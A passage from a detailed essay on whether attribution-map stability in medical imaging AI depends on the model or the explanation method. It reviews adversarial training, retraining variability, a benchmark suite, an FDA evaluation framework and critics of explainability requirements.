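In these formulas, $m$ is the steepest slope of $h$, $c$ is its largest curvature, $w$ holds the weights and $u$ is the baseline. Low curvature helps both methods, but the formula for Integrated Gradients has an extra slope term that remains even when the curvature is zero.

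Because of that term, the smoother model can have the less stable maps. Suppose model A adds up the pixel values of an image and model B adds up their sines. One pixel brightens from 0.90 to 0.91:

| Method | Attribution under A | Attribution under B | More stable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 1 → 1 (no change) | 0.622 → 0.614 (−1.3%) | A |
| Integrated Gradients, black baseline | 0.90 → 0.91 (+1.1%) | 0.783 → 0.790 (+0.8%) | B |

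Model A has no curvature, yet it has the less stable explanations under Integrated Gradients. The curvature argument applies even less to Grad-CAM, because its maps can differ between two networks that compute the same function.

### What training for smoothness does

Bhusal and colleagues tested the idea by changing how they trained the network and leaving the attribution methods alone. They used adversarial training, in which an algorithm alters each training image, within a small limit $\epsilon$, so as to raise the network's error $L$ as much as possible. The network with weights $\theta$ then learns from the altered images:

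$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(x+\delta, y; \theta) \Big]$$

This discourages the network from reacting strongly to tiny changes. They added a smoothing block to a third version of the network. The block blurs the feature maps of an early layer, mixes them and adds the result to the originals. The datasets were FMNIST (small pictures of clothing), CIFAR-10 (small photographs in ten classes) and ImageNette (ten classes from the large photo collection ImageNet). They scored the attribution maps on 1,000 images per dataset that all three versions classified correctly.

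When noise was added to the images, the ordinary networks had the least stable maps by SSIM, the adversarially trained ones did better, and the ones with smoothing did best. Part of this gain could come from the measure, because adversarial training concentrates the attribution on fewer pixels, and areas that are blank in both maps raise SSIM. But on ImageNette, where smoothing raised SSIM the most, the maps became only slightly more concentrated, so blank areas probably don't explain that gain.

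The results look different on relative output stability, the measure that divides the percentage change in the map by the change in the network's raw scores. Lower is better, and each cell lists the ordinary, adversarial and smoothed adversarial network in that order:

| Dataset | Accuracy (%) | Plain gradient | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FMNIST | 89.9 / 79.9 / 80.3 | 11.03 / 13.12 / 11.77 | 7.26 / 9.19 / 8.56 |
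| CIFAR-10 | 90.9 / 80.5 / 80.8 | 2.33 / 2.55 / 2.54 | 4.25 / 4.48 / 4.36 |
| ImageNette | 96.3 / 70.8 / 66.6 | 2.74 / 2.88 / 2.77 | 5.56 / 5.60 / 5.57 |

Adversarial training made this score worse in all six comparisons. Smoothing recovered some of the loss but never all of it, although Bhusal and colleagues describe it as restoring stability. (A later table in the same paper gives 4.16 instead of 4.36 for the smoothed CIFAR-10 network under Integrated Gradients, which would put it ahead of the ordinary one.)

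A score can get worse here even when the maps change less. Suppose a perturbation changes an ordinary network's map by 20% and its raw scores by 0.10, for a ratio of 2. After adversarial training, the same perturbation might change the map by 15% and the raw scores by 0.05, for a ratio of 3. The ratio rises because the change in the raw scores halves, while the change in the map falls by only a quarter. Adversarial training aims to make the outputs less sensitive, so some effect of this kind is likely. Measuring its size would require separate figures for the changes in the maps and in the raw scores.

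Training changed the scores in the same direction under the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients in every comparison in the table, which supports the model view. But the methods disagreed when Bhusal and colleagues swapped the Gaussian blur for a median filter, which replaces each value with the middle value of its neighbours. On FMNIST, the network with the median filter had the best score of all five versions under the plain gradient (10.01) and the worst under Integrated Gradients (11.94). This reversal between two closely related methods comes from a study that set out to show the importance of training, though it may partly reflect chance because they trained only one network per version. On ImageNette, the median filter improved on the ordinary network under both methods.

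The smoother models were less accurate, by about ten percentage points on FMNIST and CIFAR-10 and by 25 or more on ImageNette. A hospital would probably not accept that loss for a steadier heatmap. Bhusal and colleagues also showed gradient maps from FMNIST and CIFAR-10 to 65 graduate students with experience in computer vision. The students put more trust in the less accurate networks. On a five-point scale, their trust in the model's classification averaged 2.02 for the ordinary networks, 3.08 after adversarial training and 3.14 with smoothing.

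### Retraining is a different problem

The curvature bound limits how much one function's map can change as the input changes, but not how much the maps of two functions can differ. Suppose two pixels are always equal in the training data. One training run may produce a linear model that uses only the left pixel, and another a linear model that uses only the right. Neither model has any curvature, so each model's gradient map stays the same for every input, but the two maps highlight different pixels.

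A small medical study suggests that adversarial training doesn't remove this problem. In *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training*, Margeloiu, Simidjievski and colleagues (2020) trained a network on 2,400 photographs of three kinds of skin lesion. Judging by eye, they found that adversarial training gave sharper maps, which mostly highlighted the lesion and sometimes its changes in colour. But some maps highlighted hairs or dark patches, and the limit $\epsilon$ used in training greatly affected the map. They thought this was partly because saliency methods are unstable under "training noise", the randomness of the training process, and called for research into why.

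Researchers have long known that equally accurate models can rely on different evidence, which they call the Rashomon effect. *EvoXplain* (Bensmail, 2026) tests whether this happens when a model is retrained with the same data and the same type of model. The main experiment used logistic regression, a simple model that adds up weighted features and converts the sum to a probability. Bensmail trained it 1,000 times on each of ten splits of two datasets, one with 569 breast tumours and the other with about 7,200 criminal defendants. Bensmail then used SHAP to compute a list of feature importances for each trained model, and a clustering algorithm to sort the lists into groups.

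On every split of both datasets, the models' explanations formed two groups, and the models in each group were almost equally accurate. Mean accuracy was 96–98% for the tumours and 68–70% for the defendants. For one malignant tumour, a typical model from one group gave a 72% probability of cancer and a typical model from the other gave 4%. Bensmail concludes that we should treat interpretability as a property of a model class under repeated training, rather than of one trained model.

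The two groups came from differences in regularisation strength, a setting that limits how large the weights can grow. Bensmail varied it ten-thousandfold, and when it was fixed, all 1,000 runs on each split gave a single group. Random seeds did not cause the groups, because the algorithm that fitted the logistic regressions always finds the same solution for a given dataset and settings. The experiment shows that a developer's choice of settings can change the explanation without affecting accuracy, a narrower result than the paper's title, *When Machine Learning Models Agree on Predictions but Disagree on Why*, suggests.

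There's also reason to doubt that the groups are real. As Bensmail describes the procedure, it subtracts the average explanation from each one and stretches what is left to length one before clustering. Suppose four models give two features these importances:

| Model | Importances | After subtracting the average | After stretching |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.50, 0.50) | (−0.015, 0.015) | (−0.71, 0.71) |
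| 2 | (0.51, 0.49) | (−0.005, 0.005) | (−0.71, 0.71) |
| 3 | (0.52, 0.48) | (0.005, −0.005) | (0.71, −0.71) |
| 4 | (0.53, 0.47) | (0.015, −0.015) | (0.71, −0.71) |

Four nearly identical, evenly spaced explanations have turned into two groups at opposite ends of the scale. The same pattern could appear if the explanation drifted gradually as regularisation got weaker. Bensmail replies to a related worry by pointing out that both groups contain the full range of regularisation strengths. But if the data are fixed and the fitting is deterministic, nearly identical settings should give nearly identical explanations, except at the border between groups. Either something else varied between the runs, or the recorded settings don't match the explanations.

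The disagreement about individual tumours doesn't depend on the clustering, and I find it more convincing. Two models with equal accuracy can compute quite different functions, and their explanations *should* then differ. Stability under retraining therefore depends on the whole training process, including the range of settings a developer would accept, so nobody can measure it from a single trained network. However, Bensmail's reported results all use SHAP, so we can't tell from them whether two training processes would rank the same way for stability under another attribution method.

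### The case for the method

The most direct evidence that either the model or the method accounts for most of an explanation's stability comes from the Feature Attribution Stability Suite. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar applied four methods to four networks trained on ImageNet: ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, ConvNeXt-Tiny and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. The methods were Grad-CAM, Integrated Gradients, LIME and GradientSHAP, which estimates Shapley values from gradients. The images came from ImageNet, CIFAR-10 and COCO, which contains everyday scenes with several objects.

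They altered every image in five ways: a 15-degree rotation, a 20-pixel shift, a brightness increase of half, random noise and strong JPEG compression. If the predicted class changed, they dropped the pair. For the rest, they averaged three measures of similarity between the two maps: SSIM, rank correlation and the overlap of the 100 highest values. These are the mean scores, on which 1 is perfect:

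| Method | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.722 | 0.717 | 0.671 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.457 | 0.540 | 0.444 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.429 | 0.494 | 0.426 |
| LIME | 0.332 | 0.368 | 0.320 |

Grad-CAM ranked first for stability in all twelve combinations of network and dataset. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar found that it led Integrated Gradients by 0.21 on average, while the largest difference between networks under one method was 0.09. They conclude that stability is "primarily method-intrinsic", and that practitioners gain more from choosing the right method than from changing the network. If they are right, Elangovan and Ting's worry about model rankings concerns the smaller part of the problem.

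The gap looks even wider in the rank correlations. The suite rescales them so that two unrelated maps score 0.5 instead of 0, which means Integrated Gradients' score of 0.603 on ImageNet is an ordinary rank correlation of only 0.21, against 0.93 for Grad-CAM. After a change that does not alter the prediction, the order of pixels in an Integrated Gradients map is only weakly related to the order before.

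### How much of the gap is blur?

Grad-CAM's lead may come largely from its coarse grid, which has only seven by seven cells on a standard convolutional network. Integrated Gradients calculates a separate value for each colour channel of every pixel. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar themselves suggest that the coarse grid acts as a low-pass filter, blurring out small changes.

A simple calculation shows how strong this effect can be. Suppose two maps share a broad pattern, constant within blocks of 32 by 32 pixels, and each map has its own random noise, as strong as the pattern. The expected pixel-by-pixel correlation between the maps is 0.5. Averaging each block into one cell shrinks the noise by a factor of 32 and raises the correlation to 0.999. The maps contain the same evidence, but at the lower resolution they look almost perfectly stable. To separate the effect of the method from that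 of the resolution, the suite would have to shrink the Integrated Gradients maps to the same grid before comparing them.

Rotation adds to Grad-CAM's advantage. A 15-degree turn moves a spot 80 pixels from the centre by about 21 pixels. The suite doesn't turn the map back before comparing, which lowers the scores of finely detailed maps more than those of maps with broad blobs. This strongly affects the averages, because rotation and noise account for nearly all the image pairs that passed the filter.

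On average, 31% of the pairs kept their prediction after rotation, 35% after noise, about 1% after a brightness change or JPEG compression, and 0.1% after the shift. These figures are strangely low, since ImageNet classifiers usually tolerate such changes well. The remaining pairs come from the images and networks with the most robust predictions, so they are not a random sample. The COCO maps also seem to explain the output of an untrained layer, because Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar replaced each network's final layer with a new one for COCO's 80 classes and did no fine-tuning.

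Some of the published figures also contradict each other:

| Reported figure | Conflict |
|---|---|
| Grad-CAM's lowest score for any network on ImageNet is 0.790 | Its mean over the networks is 0.722, and a mean can't be below the lowest value |
| Networks differ by at most 0.09 under one method | ViT-B/16 scores 0.546 under Integrated Gradients on COCO, where the mean is 0.444. The other three must then average 0.410, so the difference is at least 0.136 |
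| On average, 63.3% of ImageNet pairs kept their prediction | The highest rates for the five alterations average only 41% |
| Every condition kept at least 553 pairs | The shift kept at most 0.6%, which is 240 of the 40,000 ImageNet images |

Some averages may leave out conditions that others include. For instance, if the retention rates by dataset covered only rotation and noise, they would nearly match the rates by alteration. The claim that the method gap is "roughly twice" the architecture gap is unreliable until this is resolved. The ranking of the methods is more reliable because Grad-CAM leads by a wide margin on all three datasets, but the order of the lowest methods depends on the measure. LIME has the lowest average score, yet its 100 highest values overlap slightly more than those of Integrated Gradients on every dataset.

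### What a large method effect leaves open

How much of stability comes from the method depends on which methods and networks are tested, so "the method matters most" would partly reflect that selection even if the figures were perfect. Integrated Gradients and GradientSHAP differ by less than 0.05 on each dataset. If the suite had tested only these two methods, the difference of 0.09 between networks would have been the larger effect, reversing the conclusion. Adding an adversarially trained network could also increase the spread between models.

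*A Benchmark Study on the Reliability of Explainability Methods* (2026) illustrates how the choice of data can matter too. It covers ten medical imaging datasets but leaves out the two chest X-ray sets in the same collection, one for severe class imbalance and the other because the metrics varied too much, so its results can't show which factor matters most for chest X-rays.

However large the method effect is, a developer choosing between two networks needs to know whether their order holds when the method changes. In the suite, ViT-B/16 had the highest score under Integrated Gradients on all three datasets, but ConvNeXt-Tiny had the highest under Grad-CAM on ImageNet. If these scores are right, the two networks swap places on ImageNet when the method changes, as the pair view predicts. The reversal is weaker evidence than it seems, because the reported Grad-CAM scores on ImageNet span only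 0.039 and are among the figures that are inconsistent with each other.

Brain imaging offers better support for the method view. *Establishing the robustness metric as a scalable proxy for clinical relevance* (2026) compares seven metrics for scoring explanations, using eight attribution methods and several network architectures. The scans came from UK Biobank, a large British health study, and ADNI, an American study of Alzheimer's disease. Many common metrics barely correlated with clinical evidence, and architecture often influenced them more than explanation quality did. *Rethinking Robustness* (2025) examines a similar concern, bias in earlier robustness metrics, by comparing accurate and inaccurate networks trained on the same data, including chest X-rays.

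The brain study's robustness metric, which measures how stable maps are across random training initialisations, consistently agreed with measurements of brain tissue, the volumes of brain regions and radiologists' judgements. It also separated the quality of the method from the effect of the architecture. We would expect the opposite if stability came mainly from the model. The result also suggests that stability under retraining, which Bensmail treats as a property of the training process, can help researchers choose between methods.

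*Applications of interpretable deep learning in neuroimaging*, a review, found that 62 of 75 studies did not evaluate the robustness of their explanations. The other 13 used varying standards. One study compared attention maps from networks trained on two different datasets and found a correlation of 0.59, which the review counts as stable. At that level, one map accounts for only about 35% of the variation in the other.

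The brain study's result is also compatible with ranking reversals. A metric can be free of architectural bias because every network gets about the same *average* score across the methods. In the additive model from the previous section, the model effect is then near zero, so even a small interaction is enough to reverse the order of two networks.

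## The case for testing only the method that users will see

The stability ranking of two networks may change with the attribution method, which matters to a developer who is still choosing between them. But a hospital that buys a finished device gets one network and one attribution method, and its radiologists see only the maps that this pair produces. If the device displays LayerCAM maps, no diagnosis depends on what Grad-CAM++ would have shown. On this view, developers should test the pair they ship, under the conditions in which doctors will use it, and need not test any other method.

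Testing a second method could lead to a worse choice. Elangovan and Ting recommend DenseNet201 over InceptionV3 for devices that rely on explanations, because DenseNet201 was about equally stable under fine-tuning with LayerCAM (an IoU of 0.699) and Grad-CAM++ (0.690). InceptionV3 scored 0.777 with LayerCAM and 0.643 with Grad-CAM++. If these scores are right, a developer who ships LayerCAM maps would get more stable ones from InceptionV3, and one who ships Grad-CAM++ maps would pick DenseNet201 from the Grad-CAM++ scores alone. DenseNet201's consistency across methods helps only a developer who hasn't settled on a method or may change it later.

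The most developed framework for testing explanations in this way comes from four scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which clears medical devices for sale. In *Evaluating Explainability*, Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2026) assess the explanations that a device gives its users. None of their four criteria requires a second method, though they don't argue against cross-method validation.

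### Four criteria in a fixed order

| Criterion | What it measures | Typical test |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Stability of the map under small changes to the input | Compare the maps of the original and the altered image |
| Plausibility | Match with what an expert would mark | Measure the overlap with outlined lesions |
| Fidelity | Match with what the model actually used | Randomise the model's weights, or delete the highlighted region |
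| Usefulness | Benefit to the person doing the task | Have clinicians work with and without the explanation |

When testing consistency, the changes should resemble what happens in a clinic, such as image noise or patient movement. Lago and colleagues suggest comparing the maps from before and after the change using SSIM, IoU or the mean squared error, which is the average squared difference between their pixel values. The consistency criterion doesn't cover retraining or fine-tuning, which Elangovan and Ting studied. This omission doesn't matter while a device's weights are frozen. But when the manufacturer updates the model, the device contains a new model-method pair, so by the same reasoning the shipped method's maps should be compared before and after the update.

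A plausibility test can compare the heatmap with an expert's outline of the lesion or with a record of where radiologists looked, which also captures the surrounding tissue they use as context. A good match is weak evidence about the model's reasoning. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a study of breast MRI, points out that a heatmap may overlap with a lesion because of image structure or preprocessing.

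Fidelity tests check more directly whether an explanation reflects the model. If an attribution map stays the same after testers replace the model's learned weights with random ones, the map can't depend on what the model learned. In a deletion test, removing the feature with the highest attribution should change the model's output more than removing any other feature. Testers can also apply the method to a model whose reasoning they know, such as a decision tree, and check whether the explanation matches.

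Lago and colleagues put consistency first because doctors can't rely on a map that changes erratically under ordinary conditions, whatever its other merits. This order also saves money, because developers can test the first three criteria on images they already have and only need to pay for a study with clinicians if a method passes all three.

The case for testing plausibility before fidelity is weaker. Lago and colleagues give the example of a flawed classifier that separates sick from healthy patients using patient information in the image background. A faithful map would highlight that background and score badly on plausibility, so a developer who followed the order strictly would discard the map before learning that it had correctly shown the classifier's flaw. Lago and colleagues also advise evaluating plausibility and fidelity independently, which would avoid the problem, but this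 is hard to do when a method must pass one test to reach the next.

Usefulness is the criterion closest to the argument from the shipped device, because it concerns what users do with the explanation. Good scores on the other three criteria can't replace it. Lago and colleagues cite an experiment in which people took 140% more time to answer questions with a graph-based explanation, while ordinary heatmaps didn't slow them down. After the researchers added interactive arrows to the graphs, response times fell by 30% and accuracy rose by 30%. In another study they cite, radiologists performed worse when researchers deliberately showed them incorrect computer marks.

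Few medical imaging studies test whether explanations help users. *Uncertainty-Calibrated Explainable Artificial Intelligence for Fetal Ultrasound Plane Classification* (2026), a review of 78 studies, found that 63 used an explanation technique and 22 measured faithfulness, but only four had evidence from users that explanations improved their decisions or helped them judge when to trust the model. *AI in Point-of-Care Imaging for Clinical Decision Support*, a review of 20 studies, found two that showed explanations to clinical users and none that checked whether the users understood them. Researchers have rarely done full testing under the conditions of use, even though it sounds like the modest option.

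### What the scorecard records

Lago and colleagues propose that a scorecard accompany each device. One part gives the test results, and the other describes the explanation method under four headings:

- **Overview:** the method's name, type and description, a reference, and the software and version that implement it.
- **Context of use:** the intended audience, the task and the model.
- **Limitations and recommendations:** the method's assumptions, and cases where it fails or misleads.
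- **Validation setting:** how the developer tested it, including any user studies.

Since the card names both the model and the method, its scores already apply to a model–method pair. The software version matters because Lerma and Lucas found that programs called "Grad-CAM" can calculate different things. The 2025 preprint of *Evaluating Explainability* listed the software but not its version; the journal article added the version. Neither paper lists separate entries for the layer, target class, normalisation or threshold. A developer could include these details in the description, but unless the card requires them, two devices with different attribution operators could have identical entries.

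*Regulatory Approval Is Not Enough* (2026) analyzed the FDA's public summaries of AI devices and found that fewer than 10% documented explainability. The confidential submissions behind those summaries may contain more.

### The mammography case study

Lago and colleagues tried out the first three criteria on a Faster R-CNN, a network that proposes boxes where an object might be and then scores each box. They trained it to find lesions with a radius of 7 mm in simulated mammograms of fatty breasts, where it reached a perfect AUC of 1. For the test, they used 150 simulated images, half of them with one lesion, and reduced the radius to 5 mm to make the task harder. Because the images were simulated, they knew the exact position of every lesion and could produce the same image at several radiation doses, which would be unethical with real patients.

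They compared two attribution methods. Ablation CAM switches off one feature map at a time and uses the relative drop in the class score as that map's weight. Eigen CAM looks for the strongest pattern across all the feature maps and doesn't use the class score at all. Let $y^c_k$ be the score with feature map $k$ switched off. Let $A$ be a matrix with one row per position and one column per feature map, and $v_1$ its first right singular vector, the combination of feature maps with the most total activation. Then

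$$L_{\text{Ablation}} = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \frac{y^c - y^c_k}{y^c}\, A^k\Big), \qquad L_{\text{Eigen}} = A\,v_1$$

Suppose one feature map responds to ordinary breast tissue, with activations (10, 10, 0) at three positions, and another responds to a lesion, with (0, 0, 3). Switching off the tissue map leaves the lesion score at 5, and switching off the lesion map cuts it to 1. Ablation CAM therefore gives the maps weights of 0 and 0.8, and its heatmap, (0, 0, 2.4), highlights only the lesion. The tissue map has the larger activations, so Eigen CAM returns (10, 10, 0) and misses the lesion.

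Lago and colleagues tested consistency by varying the dose and the image rotation. The SSIM, IoU and mean squared error of the heatmaps fluctuated notably while the detector's accuracy remained stable, so an accuracy check alone would have missed this. However, their example rotation is 50 degrees, far more than the "slight image rotations" in their definition of consistency, so part of the fluctuation may come from changes that would never occur in a clinic.

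Ablation CAM matched the lesions significantly better than Eigen CAM. According to the preprint, Eigen CAM scored lower because it gives a more global picture of the image's features, which can miss a small lesion, much as in the three-position example.

Ablation CAM also did better on fidelity. When Lago and colleagues masked the region that each method highlighted most, the detector's accuracy fell for Ablation CAM's region but not for Eigen CAM's, so the detector evidently didn't need the region that Eigen CAM had marked as most important. They also randomised the detector's layers and compared how much each method's maps changed, because random weights ruin the detector's accuracy whichever method explains it. They rated Ablation CAM higher on this test too.

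They acknowledge that accuracy can drop after such a change even if the model's reasoning stays the same. For instance, a masked square may confuse a detector that has never seen one. That confusion can't fully explain the drop here, because masking Eigen CAM's region caused no such drop.

The simulated images also make the test easier than it would be with real scans. The positive and negative images are meant to differ only in whether a lesion is present, so an accurate detector has little else to rely on, and a plausible map will usually be faithful too. Real scans can contain scanner marks and other clues that correlate with disease. The framework would be most valuable for those scans, and Lago and colleagues plan to apply it to clinical data.

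A more basic limitation is that the framework sets no thresholds for passing. Lago and colleagues leave developers to define and justify these for each application, because some tasks may need high consistency and others high fidelity. But requiring methods to "pass" consistency first can't rule any out until someone sets a threshold. If developers set it after seeing their results, they can make almost any method pass.

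The article also carries a disclaimer that it doesn't represent FDA's views or policy. FDA's related software, the *Vision Transformer Explainability Evaluator*, scores heatmaps from transformers on plausibility, fidelity and consistency. Its consistency scores include SSIM and the relative stability measures that Agarwal and colleagues introduced. FDA also warns that it hasn't evaluated whether the tool is suitable in any specific context of use.

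### Where the pair view agrees and disagrees

Elangovan and Ting object that testing one well-chosen method assumes there is a good way to choose it. Researchers have no agreed rule for matching methods to networks, and Elangovan and Ting attribute Grad-CAM's dominance in medical imaging to historical convention.

Developers do not need a general rule if they try several methods on their own model. Barekatain and Glocker (2025), in *Evaluating the Explainability of Vision Transformers in Medical Imaging*, compared four kinds of transformer under Grad-CAM and a version of attention rollout that also uses gradients. On images of blood cells and breast ultrasound scans, Grad-CAM with DINO, a transformer that learns its features without labels, gave the most faithful and best-localised maps. A developer could choose a model and method this way, then test the pair on new images, since the best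 of several noisy scores tends to be too high.

Such a comparison involves several methods, but it doesn't require them to agree. Eigen CAM's poor fidelity in the mammography study is a good reason not to ship it, but not a reason to distrust the Ablation CAM maps. This is a problem for making cross-method validation a general requirement, because if a developer adds a bad method as the second test, its instability may reveal nothing about the model or the maps that doctors will see.

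Elangovan and Ting also argue that a model whose maps stay stable under input noise but not under a change of attribution method has the same fragility that consistency tests are meant to detect. But when a device is in use, its inputs vary from one scan to the next because patients move and radiation doses differ, while its attribution method changes only when someone changes the software.

Their remaining objection is that a result for one method is weak evidence about the model's reasoning. A developer who claims only that the shipped maps are stable can accept this, but doctors may read more into the maps. A radiologist who sees a steady highlight over the left lung will probably conclude that the model relied on the left lung, and Lago and colleagues define explainability as translating a model's "internal reasoning mechanisms" into a form people can understand. Their framework relies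 on the fidelity tests to support the radiologist's inference, but a deletion test checks the map only against the model's response to images with parts missing. Han and colleagues showed that an explanation can be accurate for one set of altered inputs and wrong for another.

Testing only the shipped pair of model and method therefore fits the weak form of the pair view, under which developers should name the method and limit their claim to it. A completed scorecard that recorded every setting would do both. The disagreement is over claims about the model itself. A vendor who advertises a network's "stable explanations", or a researcher who ranks architectures by stability, can't support that claim with Ablation CAM scores alone, even if the tests closely match the conditions of use.

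The other disagreement is about changes of method after approval. If a manufacturer replaces LayerCAM with Grad-CAM++, the device contains a new pair of model and method, which both views would require someone to test. Elangovan and Ting would also have developers prepare for such a change by choosing a network that is stable under both methods. By their scores, choosing DenseNet201 lowers IoU by 0.078 for as long as the device uses LayerCAM and raises it by 0.047 after a switch to Grad-CAM++. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how likely the switch is, and a manufacturer that has committed to one attribution method has little reason to accept the lower IoU.

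## The case that stability evidence gives false assurance

A manufacturer could test the model and attribution method it ships together, record every setting and report a high stability score, and a regulator still wouldn't know whether the device's diagnoses are right. Some critics of explainable AI therefore want regulators to rely on tested performance and give explanations little weight. Their argument implies that stability evidence can do harm, because a precise score makes unreliable evidence look rigorous.

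### Why a map can't vouch for one diagnosis

Babic, Gerke and colleagues made this case in *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021). They do not object to interpretable models, such as a decision tree short enough to read, but they criticize post hoc explanation, in which a separate calculation tries to account for a prediction a black-box model has already made. Attribution maps are the usual example in medical imaging.

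Babic and colleagues describe explanations that users get from a second, simpler algorithm, which learns to imitate the black box. The imitation can't be perfect, or it could replace the black box, so its reasons may not be the ones behind a given prediction. Babic and colleagues call the result "ersatz understanding", in which users think they understand the model better but don't. If the device makes a mistake, the explanation may also lead investigators to pursue a reason that the model never used.

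This description fits LIME better than Grad-CAM, which calculates its map from the network's own activations and gradients. But a Grad-CAM map still shows only where the network found its evidence, not what it found there. *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (Cinà, Röber and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a map that highlights a kidney. A doctor looking at the map can't tell whether the model recognised the kidney or responded to something else in the same place.

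In *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care* (2021), Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argue, as Cinà and colleagues summarise it, that explanations can be useful for studying a model over many cases but not for deciding about one patient, because users have to rely on intuition to judge whether a single explanation makes sense. Cinà and colleagues defend explainable AI, but they largely accept this point for images, where a single pixel has no meaning of its own. They reply that with data like health records, a doctor who learns that a prediction depended on the patient's glucose level can at least consider whether that is sensible.

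A stability test answers only part of this criticism. Babic and colleagues say that users can't trust an explanation algorithm unless it usually gives similar explanations for similar inputs. A developer who shows this has met one of their objections, but the explanations may still be wrong about the model. Stability could even make matters worse. Babic and colleagues expect a doctor to question a device whose explanations change erratically. If the explanations were consistently wrong, the doctor would not have that reason to question them.

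Suppose a model diagnoses 90 out of 100 patients correctly, and its attribution map is stable for 80% of the patients it gets right and 80% of those it gets wrong. Then 72 stable maps come with a correct diagnosis and 8 with a wrong one, so a doctor who learns that a map is stable should still be 90% confident in the diagnosis. Stability should raise the doctor's confidence only if it is more common when the model is right.

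In their chest X-ray experiment, Elangovan and Ting scored only images that all three networks classified correctly both before and after fine-tuning, which left out 924 of the 3,354 test images. Their scores therefore don't measure how stable the attribution maps are when the diagnosis is wrong.

Babic and colleagues would have regulators emphasize clinical trials more, at least for higher-risk devices, instead of requiring explanations. Many doctors know little about the trials behind a drug they prescribe, and trust it because the FDA approved it and other experts use it. Most AI devices have reached the US market through the 510(k) route, which requires the maker to show that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale and usually doesn't require a trial.

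Babic and colleagues also worry that an explainability requirement would rule out some of the most accurate models. In Bhusal and colleagues' adversarial training experiments, for example, the networks with steadier maps under noise were also less accurate. Babic and colleagues make an exception for decisions about fairness, such as who gets one of a limited number of dialysis machines. There they would use an interpretable model from the start, even if it were somewhat less accurate.

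Elangovan and Ting cite both 2021 papers to support the view that clinical adoption requires trustworthy explanations. Babic and colleagues argue nearly the opposite, that explainability should not be a strict requirement.

In a 2020 talk described in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, Ghassemi recommended explanations for auditing models, and said that doctors mainly need to know when a model is likely to be wrong. Stability tests suit auditing quite well, because an auditor can compare thousands of attribution maps before and after an update and look for a sudden change in one group of patients, without having to trust any single map.

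### Successors and replies

The debate over whether to require explanations from clinical AI hasn't settled since 2021. Blackman and Veerapen (2025) reviewed 34 publications that argued for or against the requirement in *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, and found neither a consensus nor a trend over time. They think doctors can appraise a black box much as they appraise a treatment, by looking at how its makers developed and tested it and whether the training data included patients like theirs.

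The best objection in Blackman and Veerapen's review is that results for AI carry over to new settings less reliably than results for drugs. One model for detecting diabetic eye disease outperformed specialists during development, but poor lighting in a hospital in Thailand produced many images it couldn't grade. Blackman and Veerapen reply that an explanation doesn't guarantee that a model will work elsewhere either. This seems right, and it also applies to stability scores, because a developer can get an excellent score using images from a single hospital.

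Two other papers also put performance or verification ahead of explanation. *Shaping the Future of AI in Organ Transplantation*, a position paper from the European Society for Organ Transplantation, bases trust on performance, with separate results for relevant patient groups. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) argues that verifying a system's outputs is more reliable than explaining them. It cites an experiment in which 457 clinicians diagnosed acute respiratory failure. Biased AI advice with explanations lowered their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points, and the explanations didn't help them notice the bias. That drop combines the effects of the advice and the explanations, and separating them would require a comparison with the same advice given without explanations.

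Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring (2026) give the fullest reply to the sceptics in *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI*. They concede that post hoc explanations don't reproduce a model's reasoning, but point out that we rely on human experts' explanations even though these often don't match the process behind the experts' judgements either. They argue that an imperfect explanation can still help a doctor predict how the model will respond to a change in the input, make fewer mistakes, and justify a decision.

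Cinà and colleagues add that regulators can use both explanations and trials. Trials are slow and expensive, and their patients are often unrepresentative. If an explanation shows that a model relies on something clinically implausible, developers can drop the model before anyone pays for a trial.

These are good arguments for some uses of explanations, but they give little support to stability scores. Finding out whether a map helps doctors predict the model's behavior or avoid mistakes requires a study with people.

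### How a true figure can mislead

A submission might state that a device's "attribution maps are stable, with a mean IoU of 0.78". Even if the developer measured this honestly, a reader could draw several wrong conclusions from it.

The most basic mistake is to treat stability as proof of correctness. Maps that ignore the model, like the painted lung-shaped ovals, would score even higher for stability. But doctors easily read a heatmap as showing the model's reasoning. In *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems*, an interview study, one radiologist said the heatmap "helps boost my confidence, because I can see what it saw". A regulator who reads that the maps are stable may likewise conclude that the model's reasoning is sound.

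The developer may also have left out a worse score from another method, as Elangovan and Ting warn. There are usually many scores to choose from. For example, four attribution methods tested at three layers and three thresholds give 36 scores for the same model, all of them true. A reviewer who sees only the highest can't tell whether it is typical.

Reporting a stability score without its settings can mislead readers even if the developer calculated only one score, because a different threshold can change the result completely, as it did for the six-cell maps. The developer also has to say what the test varied. If the test added noise to the images, a score of 0.78 is no evidence of how the maps will behave after the next round of training.

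A stability figure that was accurate at approval can also be irrelevant a year later. Elangovan and Ting imagine a device that is cleared with Grad-CAM maps, but then the manufacturer switches to LayerCAM or a hospital displays LayerCAM maps instead. The radiologist still sees a coloured patch over a lung and may not notice the change, but nobody has tested the new maps. The same can happen if a software library update changes the method's default layer but not its name.

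Finally, an average can hide a disease for which the maps are unstable. These are InceptionV3's IoU scores before and after fine-tuning, by class:

| Class | LayerCAM | Grad-CAM++ |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.806 | 0.622 |
| Tuberculosis | 0.775 | 0.688 |
| Pneumonia | 0.774 | 0.606 |
| Lung opacity | 0.767 | 0.725 |
| COVID-19 | 0.720 | 0.404 |
| Weighted average | 0.777 | 0.643 |

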